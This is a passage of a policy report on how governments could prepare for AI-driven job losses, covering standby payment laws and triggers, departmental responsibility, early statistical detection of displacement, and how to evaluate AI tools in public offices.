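A parliament can meet much of this objection by passing the law in advance and leaving it dormant until conditions reach the trigger. Suppose an emergency payment takes 18 months to legislate and another 12 months to build. If conditions reached the trigger today, in December 2026, the first payments would arrive 30 months later, in mid-2029. The next table shows how much time preparation would save if AI displaced 40,000 workers a month and a finished system took one month to switch on.

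| In place when conditions reach the trigger | Remaining lead time | First payments | Workers displaced before then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30 months | June 2029 | 1,200,000 |
| The law | 12 months | December 2027 | 480,000 |
| The law and the payment system | 1 month | January 2027 | 40,000 |

A government that began preparing today would finish in June 2029. In GO-Science's two most disruptive scenarios, large and sudden shifts in employment begin that year. On these assumptions, to be ready for them, a government would have to start now or prepare faster, for example by building the system while parliament debated the law.

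The United States has had a standby law of this kind since 1970. Its Extended Benefits programme lengthens unemployment insurance in a state when the share of insured workers claiming benefits passes a set level and is well above its level in recent years. But in the recession of 1990–91 few states met the conditions, and Congress had to pass a separate emergency programme. The usefulness of a standby law therefore depends on its threshold, and somebody has to check regularly that the threshold and the payment system still fit the economy.

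### False alarms and late action

A sensitive trigger starts help sooner than a strict one, but it also causes more false alarms by reacting to ordinary fluctuations. Suppose benefit claims jump eight times in ten years, and only two of the jumps begin a lasting wave of job losses. Each false alarm would cost £200 million in unnecessary payments, and each month of delay in a real wave would cost £150 million through debt, evictions and lost skills.

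| Months of high claims required | False alarms | Extra delay in each real wave | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | none | £1.2 billion |
| 3 | 2 | 2 months | £1.0 billion |
| 6 | 0 | 5 months | £1.5 billion |

In this example, the three-month trigger is cheapest. If job losses came faster and each month of delay cost £300 million, the most sensitive trigger would be cheapest, at £1.2 billion, compared with £1.6 billion and £3 billion for the other two. A threshold that suited past recessions could therefore be too strict for job losses caused by AI.

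Governments can reduce the trade-off by using several thresholds. A small rise in claims might only require a department to move staff and test its systems, while a larger and longer rise would start payments. Measures that are easy to reverse can have sensitive triggers because a false alarm does little damage, but those that are expensive or hard to withdraw need stronger evidence.

Experts disagree about whether triggers should work automatically. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026) recommends "if-then" rules that automatically impose stricter controls when certain AI capabilities appear or certain incidents occur. Senior officials would approve the thresholds, and institutions would review the arrangements every three or six months. Xavier's framework covers the risks of AI within public bodies rather than unemployment, and nobody has tested it.

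Sarma and colleagues are wary of "trip wires", thresholds that would automatically trigger a policy response when AI crosses them. AI has already passed professional exams and other milestones that once seemed remarkable, and policy did not change dramatically after any of them. Such thresholds are hard to define in advance, and people argue about what they mean once AI crosses them. Sarma and colleagues would rather use them to prompt a reassessment, for example when AI can complete software projects lasting several weeks by itself.

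This caution applies more strongly to AI capabilities than to benefit claims, which governments already count and which bear directly on whether people need help. A reasonable compromise would be for officials to review and speed up their preparations when AI advances, but for payments to start only when jobs are lost. Parliament could keep the power to stop the payments by a vote within, say, two weeks, so help would go ahead without waiting for Parliament to act, as it must under ordinary procedures.

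### Who is responsible

Triggers do not help much if nobody has the job of watching the figures and acting on them. Britain rearranged these responsibilities in July 2026, when Burnham abolished the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) and made Kanishka Narayan the first AI minister to attend Cabinet, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Kanishka Narayan becomes the UK’s first cabinet-level AI minister*. However, Ball (2026) points out in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* that Narayan is not a full cabinet minister. In a letter to a parliamentary committee that September, Narayan (2026) used the title of minister of state in the Cabinet Office.

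The Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister and coordinates departments, took over AI strategy, public-sector use of AI and the AI Security Institute. Its *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) also announced an AI taskforce and a prime ministerial adviser on AI, but did not mention displaced workers.

Policy on work has separate owners in the UK government. The government set up an AI and the Future of Work Unit in January 2026 and appointed a Minister for the Future of Work in July, according to the Institute for the Future of Work's *Building government capacity for the future of work* (2026). The institute hosted the review that recommended both, so its praise for them is not independent evidence that they are effective. The unit brings several departments together, but it was based in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which no longer exists.

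In the United States, President Donald Trump announced a task force called the "Super Intelligence Force" on 4 October 2026, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists three other members: the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office. They report to Trump and the White House chief of staff. The stated aim is to keep America in the lead while protecting Americans' interests and improving their lives, but Trump had not explained the group's powers at launch, according to The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026). None of the four runs the Treasury, the Department of Labor or the Social Security Administration, so the group looks better suited to security and AI adoption than to supporting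 displaced workers.

In 2025 South Korea created a national AI strategy committee chaired by the president and raised its science minister to deputy prime minister. The president can settle disputes between ministries, and the deputy prime minister has a department's staff and budget to carry out decisions. Their seniority alone doesn't show that the committee or the ministry has prepared for mass unemployment.

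The main argument for a central unit is that displacement crosses departmental boundaries. A wave of job losses would affect benefits, training, tax revenue and local economies within months, and without a central unit each department would plan for a different future. A unit close to the prime minister can also make reluctant departments cooperate. Ball describes how the Government Digital Service, which Britain set up in 2011 to put public services online, relied on the Cabinet Office's power for its early success. In July the government moved the service to the culture department, which traditionally has much less influence.

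Departments have the money, the legal powers, the records and the staff. A central unit can decide that 500,000 people need support by Friday, but only the benefits department can pay them. The British government also justified DSIT's abolition by arguing that technology is part of every area of policy and not a separate sector. Ball sees a risk that responsibility for AI is now spread so thinly that nobody will take charge of it. Kendall's proposal for an AI minister in every department would make one person responsible in each, but somebody would still have to resolve disagreements between the ministers.

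It would probably work best for a central unit to maintain the scenarios, watch the triggers and publish progress, while departments build and run the measures. Each measure would need one owner with the legal power and budget to start it. For an emergency payment, the owner could be the benefits minister, with a named senior official who keeps the system ready and reports on every rehearsal. The finance ministry would agree in advance to release the money, so the owner would not have to negotiate for it during the crisis.

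Reorganisation threatens any such arrangement. In July, a consultant who works closely with the British government told Ball that no work would get done until September or October at the earliest, while officials found out whom they now worked for. DSIT lasted about three years, only a little longer than the 30 months it would take to prepare the emergency payment. Responsibility should therefore belong to a post rather than a person, and a government that abolishes a department should announce on the same day who takes over each of its triggers.

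## Detecting job losses early enough to act

If a government starts payments when benefit claims rise, the payments will start late if the claims figures are late, and may never start if the people affected cannot claim. Suppose a bank that normally hires 100 graduates a year gives their work to AI agents and hires none. It dismisses nobody, so it files no layoff notice and none of its staff claim benefits. The graduates look for work elsewhere, and no official record links them to the bank.

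In *The Consequences Of Inaction On AI-Driven Job Loss Are Coming Into View*, Powell (2026) calls the choice between spending early and waiting for evidence a "timing trap". Better statistics could give a government several more months to act, but it would still face that choice.

### Seven sources of evidence

The table lists the evidence from the earliest and most indirect to the latest and most complete. The order is rough because claims figures often come out sooner than payroll studies.

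| Source | What it shows | Typical delay | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI companies' usage data | Which tasks people give to AI | Weeks, but often months between releases | Whether anyone lost work |
| Job adverts | Vacancies and the skills employers want | Days | Jobs never advertised |
| Payroll companies' records | Headcount, hiring and pay by age and occupation | One to two months | Firms that use another payroll company, and the self-employed |
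| Layoff notices | Large planned layoffs | None, as they come before the layoff | Small layoffs and hiring freezes |
| Benefit claims | People who lost a job and claimed | Two weeks after the month ends | People who never got a job or don't qualify |
| Household surveys | Work and unemployment among everyone | Weeks | Changes in small groups |
| Tax and social insurance records | Nearly all employees' jobs and pay | Six to nine months in the United States | Often the worker's occupation |

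Data on AI use provide the earliest signal because people have to use AI before it can displace anyone. Anthropic's index sorts conversations with Claude by occupation and by whether the user hands over a task or works on it with the model. But the data can look the same whether a clerk is drafting letters with Claude or an employer has replaced the clerk with Claude. *Tracking AI-Related Job Loss Using Unemployment Insurance Claims Data in California* (Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues, 2026) also warns that Claude's users are disproportionately in technology jobs.

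Job adverts are almost as quick, but many employers fill posts through referrals and never advertise them. The economists Rodgers and Kassens searched adverts for AI skills, and said in CIO Dive that the results show how job content is changing, "not whether firms are using AI to automate jobs". Adverts may also be getting less reliable. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) cites evidence that generative AI can lead employers to post more vacancies with less intention of filling them.

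Payroll records show who has a job. ADP, an American company, runs the payroll for firms with more than 26 million workers. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard* uses a sample of ADP's records to track employment by age and exposure to AI. The sample contains few firms with fewer than ten employees, and job titles are missing for about 30 per cent of it, though the researchers can fill in some from a worker's other records.

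Layoff notices can reach officials before anyone loses a job, but they miss smaller layoffs. California requires employers with at least 75 workers to give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff, which it defines as at least 50 people within 30 days, so a firm that lays off 40 people doesn't have to file a notice.

California also publishes the most useful claims figures. California Policy Lab's *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* (2026) matches each new claim for unemployment benefit to the AI exposure of the claimant's last job. The October figures, published on 12 November, showed about 49,800 claims a month from highly exposed occupations, 1.3 per cent fewer than in September. These are three-month averages, which smooth out random variation but are slower to show a real increase. If claims jumped by 30 per cent, the average would rise by only 10 per cent in the first month. The figures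 also exclude the self-employed and young people who have earned too little to qualify for benefit.

Household surveys include both groups, but they can be interrupted. The US government did not collect its main one, the Current Population Survey, in October 2025. Tax records cover far more people. Denmark's include the earnings, hours and occupation for every employee's job each month. The nearest American equivalent, the Quarterly Workforce Indicators, gives the employer's industry but not the worker's occupation, so an accountant at a hospital counts as a hospital worker. Its release for the third quarter of 2026 included data only through the end of 2025. Tax data can be published faster. British employers report pay to the tax authority every payday, and officials publish a first count of employees within weeks.

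### How large a loss a survey can miss

If a survey reaches 300 people in an occupation and a second survey of different people a year later finds fewer, some of the difference will be due to chance. Random variation in a count of *n* people is about √*n*, and the variation in the difference between two such counts is about √(2*n*), or 24.5 here. Statisticians usually accept a difference as real if it is more than 1.96 times this figure, because chance alone would produce one that large only about once in 20 comparisons. The threshold here is therefore 48 people, or 16 per cent of 300. If the occupation had 200,000 workers, a measured loss of 30,000 jobs would fall within the margin of error.

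As a share of the occupation, the threshold is 1.96 × √(2/*n*), where *n* is the number of people surveyed in the occupation. Halving it from 16 to 8 per cent would require surveying 1,200 people instead of 300. Officials could also pool four surveys of 300, but the warning would come later.

If employment fell by 16 per cent, random error would push the measured fall below the detection threshold about half the time. The true fall would have to be about 22 per cent to give an 80 per cent chance of detecting it.

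This calculation assumes simple random samples of the same size, a constant total population, an occupation that makes up a small part of the sample, and full response with accurate job descriptions. Real surveys can be more or less precise than this. The Current Population Survey re-interviews many of the same households, which makes short-term changes easier to detect, but it also samples neighbouring households together, which usually adds error.

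Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, ran into this problem with the real survey. They grouped all highly exposed occupations and compared workers aged 22–25 with those aged 30–49. For November 2022 to June 2025, they estimated a relative fall of about 2 per cent among the young, but the margin of error ran from a 9 per cent fall to a 6 per cent rise. That range is too wide for a minister to conclude that nothing had happened.

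### What has happened to jobs so far

Payroll data gave an earlier warning. Brynjolfsson and colleagues first reported a decline in employment among young workers in August 2025, and their August 2026 revision extends the data to June 2026. They follow 3.5 to 5 million employees a month at a fixed set of firms and sort occupations into five groups by exposure to AI.

Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, employment of 22–25-year-olds has fallen about 11 per cent in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and risen about 10 per cent in the other three. Their employment in the exposed occupations is therefore 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (89 instead of 110 for every 100 employed at the start). This shortfall was 15 per cent in July 2025. Employment of 35–49-year-olds in the same exposed occupations grew by about 10 per cent.

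Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that firms hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them, and barely changed base pay. The declines are concentrated in occupations where people use AI to take over tasks rather than to help with them. There is no sign of economy-wide displacement. Total employment at these firms rose by about 6 per cent, and by about 4 per cent in the most exposed fifth of occupations.

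The researchers don't present the 19 per cent as the effect of AI. When they account for the share of workers with degrees in each occupation, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths shrinks from 18 percentage points to 9. This is hard to interpret, because AI may be best at the knowledge that degrees teach. The exposed occupations also boomed during the pandemic. Young workers' employment in them has fallen by about 30 points relative to the least exposed jobs since mid-2020, but about 13 of those points reversed the boom.

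Government records show a similar decline. In *You're (not) Hired*, Tucker (2026) found that employment of 22–24-year-olds in the most exposed industries fell by 12 per cent in the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, mainly because employers hired fewer of them. Tucker estimates that interest rates and other monetary shocks could explain up to a quarter of the relative decline.

Meng and Chen published the newest comparison of government records and the household survey in November 2026. In the government records, young workers' employment in exposed industries had fallen by about 16 per cent by the end of 2025, relative to older workers and other industries. In the household survey, the relative fall was about 12 per cent between July 2025 and September 2026. The survey took about a year longer than the payroll data to show a clear gap. The survey estimate is also sensitive to weighting,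 and shrinks to 2 per cent when each combination of occupation, state and month counts equally.

Meng and Chen also applied their method to earlier downturns, and found that young people's employment in the exposed industries fell in relative terms by about 15 per cent around the 2001 recession and 18 per cent around the 2008–09 recession. Employers evidently made such cuts long before chatbots existed. In both recessions, though, older workers in those industries lost jobs too. This time older workers' employment has held steady or risen slightly, which fits an AI explanation better than an ordinary slump but doesn't prove that AI is the cause.

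The Danish evidence points the other way. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) linked a survey of 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 exposed occupations to official employment records. It compared how chatbot users and non-users fared before and after ChatGPT's release. The 2026 revision, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, rules out average effects on earnings or hours of more than 2 per cent by December 2024. Young people's employment in exposed occupations also fell in Denmark, but no faster at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at those that did not.

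In California, Hyman and colleagues found no statewide surge in unemployment claims from occupations exposed to AI up to May 2026. However, claims rose and stayed high among exposed workers with degrees, in the San Francisco Bay Area and in technology industries. Claims also spiked after large layoffs that were plausibly due to AI, so the tracker can detect layoffs of this kind.

### Why the studies disagree

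Much of the disagreement comes from comparing different things. Two accountancy firms might both cut graduate hiring by a fifth, one because AI does the work and the other because it has lost clients to the first. AI caused both cuts, but a comparison of adopters with non-adopters would show no effect. The Stanford method, which compares occupations, would detect both cuts, along with the effects of anything else that hurt accountants, such as a fall in company mergers. The Danish study is therefore strong evidence that chatbots had not changed employment much inside the firms that used them. It is weaker evidence about whole occupations, and it ends before companies used AI agents widely.

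The California figures and the payroll data are easier to reconcile if AI mainly reduces hiring, because most of the people it affects then have no lost job on which to base an unemployment claim. If the claims tracker shows no unusual rise, that is good news about layoffs but little evidence of whether graduates can find work.

Estimates also depend on which workers the data cover. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers was 13 percentage points in ADP's records but only 2 in the American Community Survey, a much larger household survey. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the two sources agree closely on professional, information and financial services but differ mainly on education, health and public administration, where the survey shows exposed jobs growing. Because of these differences, governments should not apply the 19 per cent shortfall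 to the whole country.

Researchers can disagree about whether hiring or departures caused the same decline, depending on whether they count short jobs. Someone who starts a job in January and leaves in February adds one hire and one departure to the quarter's figures but doesn't change employment at the end of the quarter. Meng and Chen show that departures explain most of the recent relative decline when these jobs are included, while a shortage of lasting hires explains most of it when they are left out. A ministry would want to know the cause because dismissed workers may need income support, while graduates who can't get hired need a first job.

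Some economists think AI plays only a minor part in young workers' trouble finding jobs. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* (2026) attributes much of young graduates' difficulty to a low hiring rate across the economy, and finds no large AI-induced job losses in high-tech industries. In the St. Louis Fed's *How Shifts in Labor Supply and Demand Shape Outcomes for Young Workers*, Rodgers and Kassens compared five explanations, including falling labour demand and a smaller foreign-born population. They attribute roughly a third of the rise in unemployment among 18–24-year-olds to growing demand for AI skills, according to Higher Ed Dive. This differs from displacement because an employer may still want a junior analyst but insist on one who can use AI.

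The evidence that young Americans find it harder to get into jobs exposed to AI is now fairly strong, because it appears in payroll, government and survey data. AI is probably part of the cause, but nobody has a reliable estimate of its share. None of these studies finds mass displacement, and none has much data from the second half of 2026, when the strongest models arrived.

### Asking employers why they cut jobs

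Employers know more than statisticians about why they cut jobs, but they have reasons not to be fully candid. Challenger, Gray and Christmas, a firm that counts announced job cuts, found that American employers cited AI for 142,393 of them between January and November 2026, compared with 54,694 in the same months of 2025. The 2026 figure was 21 per cent of all announced cuts, according to *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026). It averages about 13,000 a month, while American employers lay off or dismiss well over a million people in an ordinary month.

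New York, by contrast, has asked about AI on its layoff notices since 2025, and Giella reports that no employer cited it in the first year. The two counts cover different places and kinds of layoff, but it is hard to believe that AI was behind a fifth of announced cuts nationally and none of the large layoffs in New York. A company may prefer to tell investors that AI is making it more efficient rather than that its sales are weak, but citing AI on a government form could attract lawsuits, union protests or attention from politicians.

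Honest employers would also struggle to report which job losses AI caused. A company that dismisses 500 people to pay for data centres has cut jobs because of AI, although no AI does their work. A company that cuts jobs after losing customers to a competitor run on AI agents will give falling sales as the reason.

Several governments are trying to get better answers:

| Place | What employers must report | Status in December 2026 |
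|---|---|---|
| New York | Whether AI contributed to a large layoff | In use since 2025 |
| Connecticut | Whether a layoff is related to AI or other technological change | In force since October 2026 |
| California | Whether AI or other automation caused a mass layoff, relocation or closure | Signed on 30 September 2026, not yet in force |
| United States | AI-related layoffs, including those at federal agencies | Bills before both houses of Congress |
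| European Union | The reasons for any mass redundancy, with no specific question about AI | In force since 1998 |

California's duty begins on 1 January 2027 according to KQED's *California Will Soon Require Employers to State It Plainly* (2026), but in July 2027 according to Giella. Employers would be safest preparing for the earlier date. The state's employment department will also have to publish quarterly summaries and study AI's effect on hiring. However, Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)* (2026) notes that the law does not change the size thresholds, notice period or penalties, so small layoffs will still go unreported.

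The federal bill has sponsors from both parties, but they will have to reintroduce it if it does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January. One sponsor, Representative Sara Jacobs, expects it to produce data on hiring as well as layoffs. That would be an advantage over the state laws, because data collected under them would not show that a bank had stopped recruiting graduates.

Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer, told Giella that without clear guidance on what counts, "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox". Questions about facts would probably work better than questions about motives. A form could ask which tasks the dismissed staff did, whether software now does them, and whether the employer plans to refill the posts. An inspector could check the answers against the employer's contracts and later hiring.

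### The cheapest improvements

The cheapest step is to copy California's tracker. Benefit offices that already record a claimant's last occupation can match it to published AI exposure scores without collecting more information from claimants. They should publish the results by age and region, because the rise in the Bay Area did not show up in California's statewide figures.

Claims will still miss people whom nobody hires, so the next priority is a monthly count of new starters under 25 in exposed occupations. A government could buy this count from payroll companies fairly quickly. Tax records would cover almost every employer, but employers might have to add one field, each worker's occupation, to the reports they send in. Every payroll system would then have to supply that information, and officials would have to check that employers used the same job categories.

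Adding a few questions about AI use to an existing survey would help separate AI from other causes of job loss if statisticians could link the answers to employment records under strict privacy rules, as Denmark does. Enlarging a household survey is much more expensive, because halving the smallest job loss it can detect requires four times as many respondents. A finance ministry with a limited budget should pay for the hiring count first and use the household survey mainly to check whether people outside the payroll and claims records are faring worse.

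## Choosing and testing uses of AI in government offices

A wave of job losses would bring more forms, letters and phone calls to the offices that handle claims. AI could help their staff keep up, if managers choose uses that work and quickly drop the ones that don't. Governments have given AI tools to tens of thousands of officials since 2024, but most of the published results are based on those officials' own estimates of the time they saved.

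### From a list of tasks to a fair test

Suppose a tax authority answers 40,000 letters a month. Managers should begin by listing what staff do with a letter and timing each step. They might find that an official spends 3 minutes locating the taxpayer's record, 5 working out what the taxpayer is asking, 12 drafting a reply and 4 checking it. Drafting would then take half of the 24 minutes, or 8,000 staff hours a month, so it would be the obvious place to look first.

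Drafting replies is also a good candidate because an official can quickly check each one against the record and the tax rules. A briefing for a minister on an unusual treaty would be a poor candidate because the office might write only two a year, and only an expert could spot the mistakes.

The consequences of an error also matter. The benefits department's Whitemail tool scans thousands of incoming letters for signs that the writer is at risk of harm. In *What opportunities does AI present for the civil service?* (Bowie, 2026), a senior official says that a false alarm does little harm, while finding someone in crisis is very valuable. That reasoning holds only if staff still read the letters the tool does not flag.

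Before switching the tool on, the office should record its handling times, error rate, backlog and number of repeat letters for a month or two. It then needs to compare work done with and without the tool over the same period, because other changes can affect the results. If taxpayers start using AI to write longer and more frequent letters, for example, the backlog could grow even though the tool works.

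The best comparison is a randomised trial, in which the office assigns the tool at random. It could randomly assign each incoming letter to ordinary or AI-assisted handling, then have experienced staff mark a sample of replies without knowing which group they came from. If the office wants to give everyone the tool eventually, it can choose at random which teams get it first and compare them with the teams still waiting.

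Errors take far more cases to measure than speed. Suppose handling times vary with a standard deviation of 8 minutes. About 250 letters in each group would then give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a two-minute difference. For error rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, the number needed in each group is roughly:

7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

To detect a rise in errors from 4 to 6 per cent, the office would have to mark about 1,860 replies in each group. A pilot of 500 letters could therefore show convincingly that AI saves time but miss that it makes 50 per cent more mistakes. If the lottery picks officials instead of letters, the trial has to be larger still, because replies by the same person tend to be similar.

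Managers should write down what they will do with the test's result before they see it, because otherwise it is tempting to call any result a success. They might extend the tool's use if it saves at least two minutes a letter without adding errors, change it if replies are faster but worse, and stop using it if it saves no time.

### How much public work AI could do

Ministers usually hear much larger figures for AI than these. The Tony Blair Institute's *The Potential Impact of AI on the Public-Sector Workforce* (2024) estimated that AI could partly automate more than 40 per cent of the tasks that British public-sector workers perform, and save a fifth of their time. It based its calculations on O*NET, an American database that breaks occupations into tasks, and on Britain's Labour Force Survey. 404 Media objected, in *AI Finds That AI Is Great In New Garbage Research*, that the results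 came largely from GPT-4, an OpenAI model, so AI was assessing its own usefulness.

The institute says AI could save £41 billion a year. It left out the time saved by overstretched professions such as nurses, which reduced the estimated saving to a sixth of all staff time. A sixth of the £240 billion public-sector pay bill is £40 billion, close to the institute's figure. The government would save that money only by employing about a million fewer people. It would also have to pay for software, better data, training and redundancies, which the institute puts at £4 billion a year at first and £7 billion a year in the following parliament.

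The claim that AI could do 62 per cent of the work of the most junior civil servants has a weaker basis. According to Government Transformation's *Government estimates AI could do 62% of administrative assistant's work*, the figure came from DSIT, which estimated how much of each grade's work was routine. The figure does not show whether AI can do that work, because DSIT's analysis, according to its method note quoted by Verdict, "does not assess the current feasibility of automating" the work.

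The published figures for other grades look odd, too. Both Government Transformation and Think Digital Partners' *All civil servants to get AI training* (2025) give 43 per cent for senior executive officers and 23 per cent for higher executive officers, the grade below. Somebody may have swapped the two figures.

An earlier official estimate, from 2023, found that almost a third of civil service tasks were routine and could be automated, but the National Audit Office (2024) noted that this estimate also didn't examine feasibility or cost.

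The most detailed estimate comes from *Beyond Automation* (Ledingham, Hollins and colleagues, 2025), which extracted 1.5 million tasks from 193,497 civil service job adverts from 2019 to 2024 and used a language model to score each task for exposure to AI. Jobs counted as fully automatable if their exposure reached 80 out of 100, and about 18 per cent did. A second model redesigned most of the others, filling the freed time with work that people do better. Jobs with the same title often had quite different scores, which is a good reason for each office to make its own list of tasks.

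Ledingham and colleagues value the cost reductions at £1.1 billion and the productivity gains at £5.2 billion. A government framework for valuing digital projects combines these into £6.3 billion of "potential annual savings", according to Digital Watch's *Government Digital Service and DSIT publish Digital and Data Benefits framework*. But more than four-fifths of that total is the value of extra work by people who would stay on the payroll. The adverts are also an unrepresentative sample of the civil service. The benefits department has 16 per cent of civil servants but only 3 per cent of the vacancies in the data, and junior grades are under-represented.

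The saving from AI can be much smaller than the share of work exposed to it. Ten administrative assistants whose work is 62 per cent routine do 6.2 posts' worth of routine work. If AI can reliably do half of that, and checking takes up a third of the time saved, the saving is about two posts. A ministry could cut two posts if all ten people worked in one office, but probably none if they worked in ten different courthouses.

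Dunton's *Automating ‘routine tasks’ could save £36bn a year, DSIT minister says* reports that the minister expected "a sizable proportion" of the government's estimated £36 billion in annual savings to be cashable, meaning that budgets could fall. The minister added that this would take substantial investment tailored to each area.

AI has improved enormously since these estimates, so they may well understate what it could do now. But that doesn't make the money figures reliable, because even with a more capable model, the government saves no cash until it employs fewer people or buys less.

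### What officials reported in the first trials

Most of the early trials tested Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into Word, Outlook, Teams and other office programs. The tools date from 2024 and early 2025, so the trials are out of date as evidence of what AI can do. They are still useful for showing how governments measure AI and how easily those measurements go wrong.

The largest British trial gave Copilot to 20,000 officials in 12 organisations from the end of September to December 2024. The Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) reports an average saving of 26 minutes a day, or 13 working days a year. The trial had no comparison group, and the average is based on users' own estimates. Users chose from ranges that went from less than five minutes to more than an hour. The analysts took the middle of each range and counted the top one as 60 minutes.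 About 17 per cent of users noticed no clear saving.

Only 7,115 users answered the survey, about 36 per cent of those with licences. People who liked the tool had more reason to reply, so the average saving of 26 minutes is probably too high for the whole group. If those who didn't reply had saved nothing, the average would have been 9 minutes, but that assumption is too harsh.

Other trials have similar weaknesses:

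- Australia's Digital Transformation Agency distributed more than 5,765 Copilot licences between January and June 2024. Agencies chose who got them, so the users may have been unusually keen or unusually suited to the tool. One of the concerns that the Digital Transformation Agency recorded was that Copilot could leave staff without deep knowledge of their subjects.
- Pennsylvania's state government tried ChatGPT with about 175 employees, who reported saving 95 minutes on the days they used it. A figure for the days of use can't be compared with Britain's average for all days.
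- British government programmers who used AI coding assistants from November 2024 to February 2025 reported saving 56 minutes a day. The official report warned that optimism might have inflated their answers, according to Civil Service World's *Cross-government AI trial finds daily 56-minute time-saving per official*. Government Transformation's *Government coders save 28 days a year with AI tools* turned the same answers into 28 working days a year.

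### Why reported savings and measured work differ

The Department for Business and Trade took part in the cross-government trial but also ran a smaller and more revealing evaluation of its own. It issued 1,000 licences, about 70 per cent to volunteers and the rest to randomly selected staff, and received 300 usable diaries. Its report, *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025), corrected the reported savings by counting time as a loss instead of a gain when an official had thrown away Copilot's output or had done a task only because Copilot was available.

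The correction cut the average saving on data analysis from 2 hours a task to 0.6, and on editing documents from 1.7 hours to 0.4. Generating images went from saving 1.5 hours to losing half an hour, because much of that work had been unnecessary. Drafting documents was left with the largest saving, at 1.3 hours, down from 1.5.

The evaluators also watched six Copilot users and five non-users do short tasks, and scored the accuracy of their results from 1 to 5 without knowing who had used Copilot.

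| Task | Time with Copilot | Time without | Accuracy with Copilot | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising reports | 12 min 37 s | 41 min 34 s | 4.0 | 2.5 |
| Writing emails | 7 min 30 s | 7 min 43 s | 4.3 | 4.0 |
| Making slides | 10 min 47 s | 18 min 30 s | 1.5 | 5.0 |
| Analysing data in Excel | 25 min 1 s | 20 min 33 s | 1.5 | 2.7 |

Eleven people are too few to settle anything, and some may have been better at Excel. Still, the diaries showed Copilot saving time on data analysis, while the Copilot users under observation were slower and less accurate. Someone who has done a task only with Copilot that week has to guess how long it would have taken without it.

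According to Microsoft's usage records, the department's users averaged 72 Copilot actions each over the three months, or 1.14 per working day. To save 26 minutes a day at that rate, each action would have to save about 23 minutes. Some actions may have saved that much, but it is more likely that the survey respondents used Copilot more than the average user did.

The Department for Business and Trade found no robust evidence that time savings from Copilot raised productivity, and colleagues without Copilot had not noticed any improvement. This does not prove that Copilot does not work, because productivity was not a key aim of the evaluation and the department collected little data on it. Some users said they spent the saved time on strategy, and others on training or a lunchtime walk, so time savings do not necessarily shorten queues.

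The Department for Work and Pensions tried to improve on these designs by comparing 1,716 Copilot users with 2,535 non-users. *An Evaluation of DWP’s Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026) puts the headline saving at 19 minutes a day. The raw difference between the groups was 10 minutes, and almost all of the increase came from adjusting for interest in AI. The analysts argue that enthusiasts would have spent longer on their tasks without Copilot. But the department asked about interest only after people had used the tool, so, as the evaluation acknowledges, using it may have changed their answers.

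Another problem is that the 19 minutes is an average of the estimates for eight separate tasks, from 9 minutes for meeting notes to 26 for searching. Together, the estimates come to about 155 minutes a day, but only 30 per cent of users said they saved more than an hour. The estimate for writing emails alone is 25 minutes, while civil servants spend around 30 minutes a day on emails, according to a UK government press release summarising research from the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI. Head-office staff may write more emails than most, but these figures are hard to reconcile, and a finance ministry should not build a budget on them.

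The trial also left out Jobcentres and other frontline offices. Across the civil service, 27 per cent of staff said in autumn 2025 that AI saved them at least an hour a week, according to Civil Service World's *People Survey 2025* (2026). An average of 26 minutes a day is more than two hours a week. Many civil servants had no Copilot licence, and a work coach with back-to-back appointments has little paperwork for Copilot to speed up.

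### Randomised trials and the gap on AI agents

The Central Bank of Ireland ran one of the few randomised trials in a public body. *Assessing Generative AI value in a public sector context* (2025) tested 143 staff, about 7 per cent of the bank's workforce, on understanding documents and analysing data. On the document task, staff with AI scored 17 per cent higher for quality and finished 34 per cent faster. On the data task, their quality scores were 12 per cent lower and they were no faster. The British department's tiny observed test found much the same pattern, but it did not assign the tool at random. The Irish trial is better evidence than any average across a whole job that the benefits of that generation of AI depended on the task.

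*Generative AI in Action* (2026) describes a larger randomised trial among customer service staff on Alibaba's shopping platform in China. With an AI assistant, staff identified problems sooner, finished chats faster and received higher ratings. But customers were no less likely to come back for more help, which suggests that the assistant did not help staff solve more of their problems. When the best performers used it, they spent more time on other chats, and their customers came back straight away more often.

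A taxpayer may rate a quick, polite answer highly and then write again a week later because it was wrong. An office that measures success by the number of replies would count both replies as successes. For tax and benefits offices, repeat contact within 30 days is a better measure, and most can collect it from records they already hold.

Trials of AI agents in government offices are much rarer, although agents are now the more important technology. The AI Security Institute has designed a randomised trial of AI on simulated workplace tasks common to many professions, which should help separate AI's effect from volunteers' enthusiasm. But a simulated task is shorter and tidier than a real tax case that passes through several computer systems.

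Minutes saved per official is the wrong measure for agents, because an agent may handle a case while the official does something else. An office could first give the agent copies of 2,000 real cases, with no power to act on them, while staff decide the cases as usual. Experienced officials would then review every case where the agent and staff disagreed, and a sample of those where they agreed, in case both had made the same mistake. The office would learn how many cases the agent can finish correctly, how often a person would have to step in, and how serious its errors are. A good result would justify a limited live trial, with the safeguards that decisions about people's money require.

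### Probation meetings and public consultations

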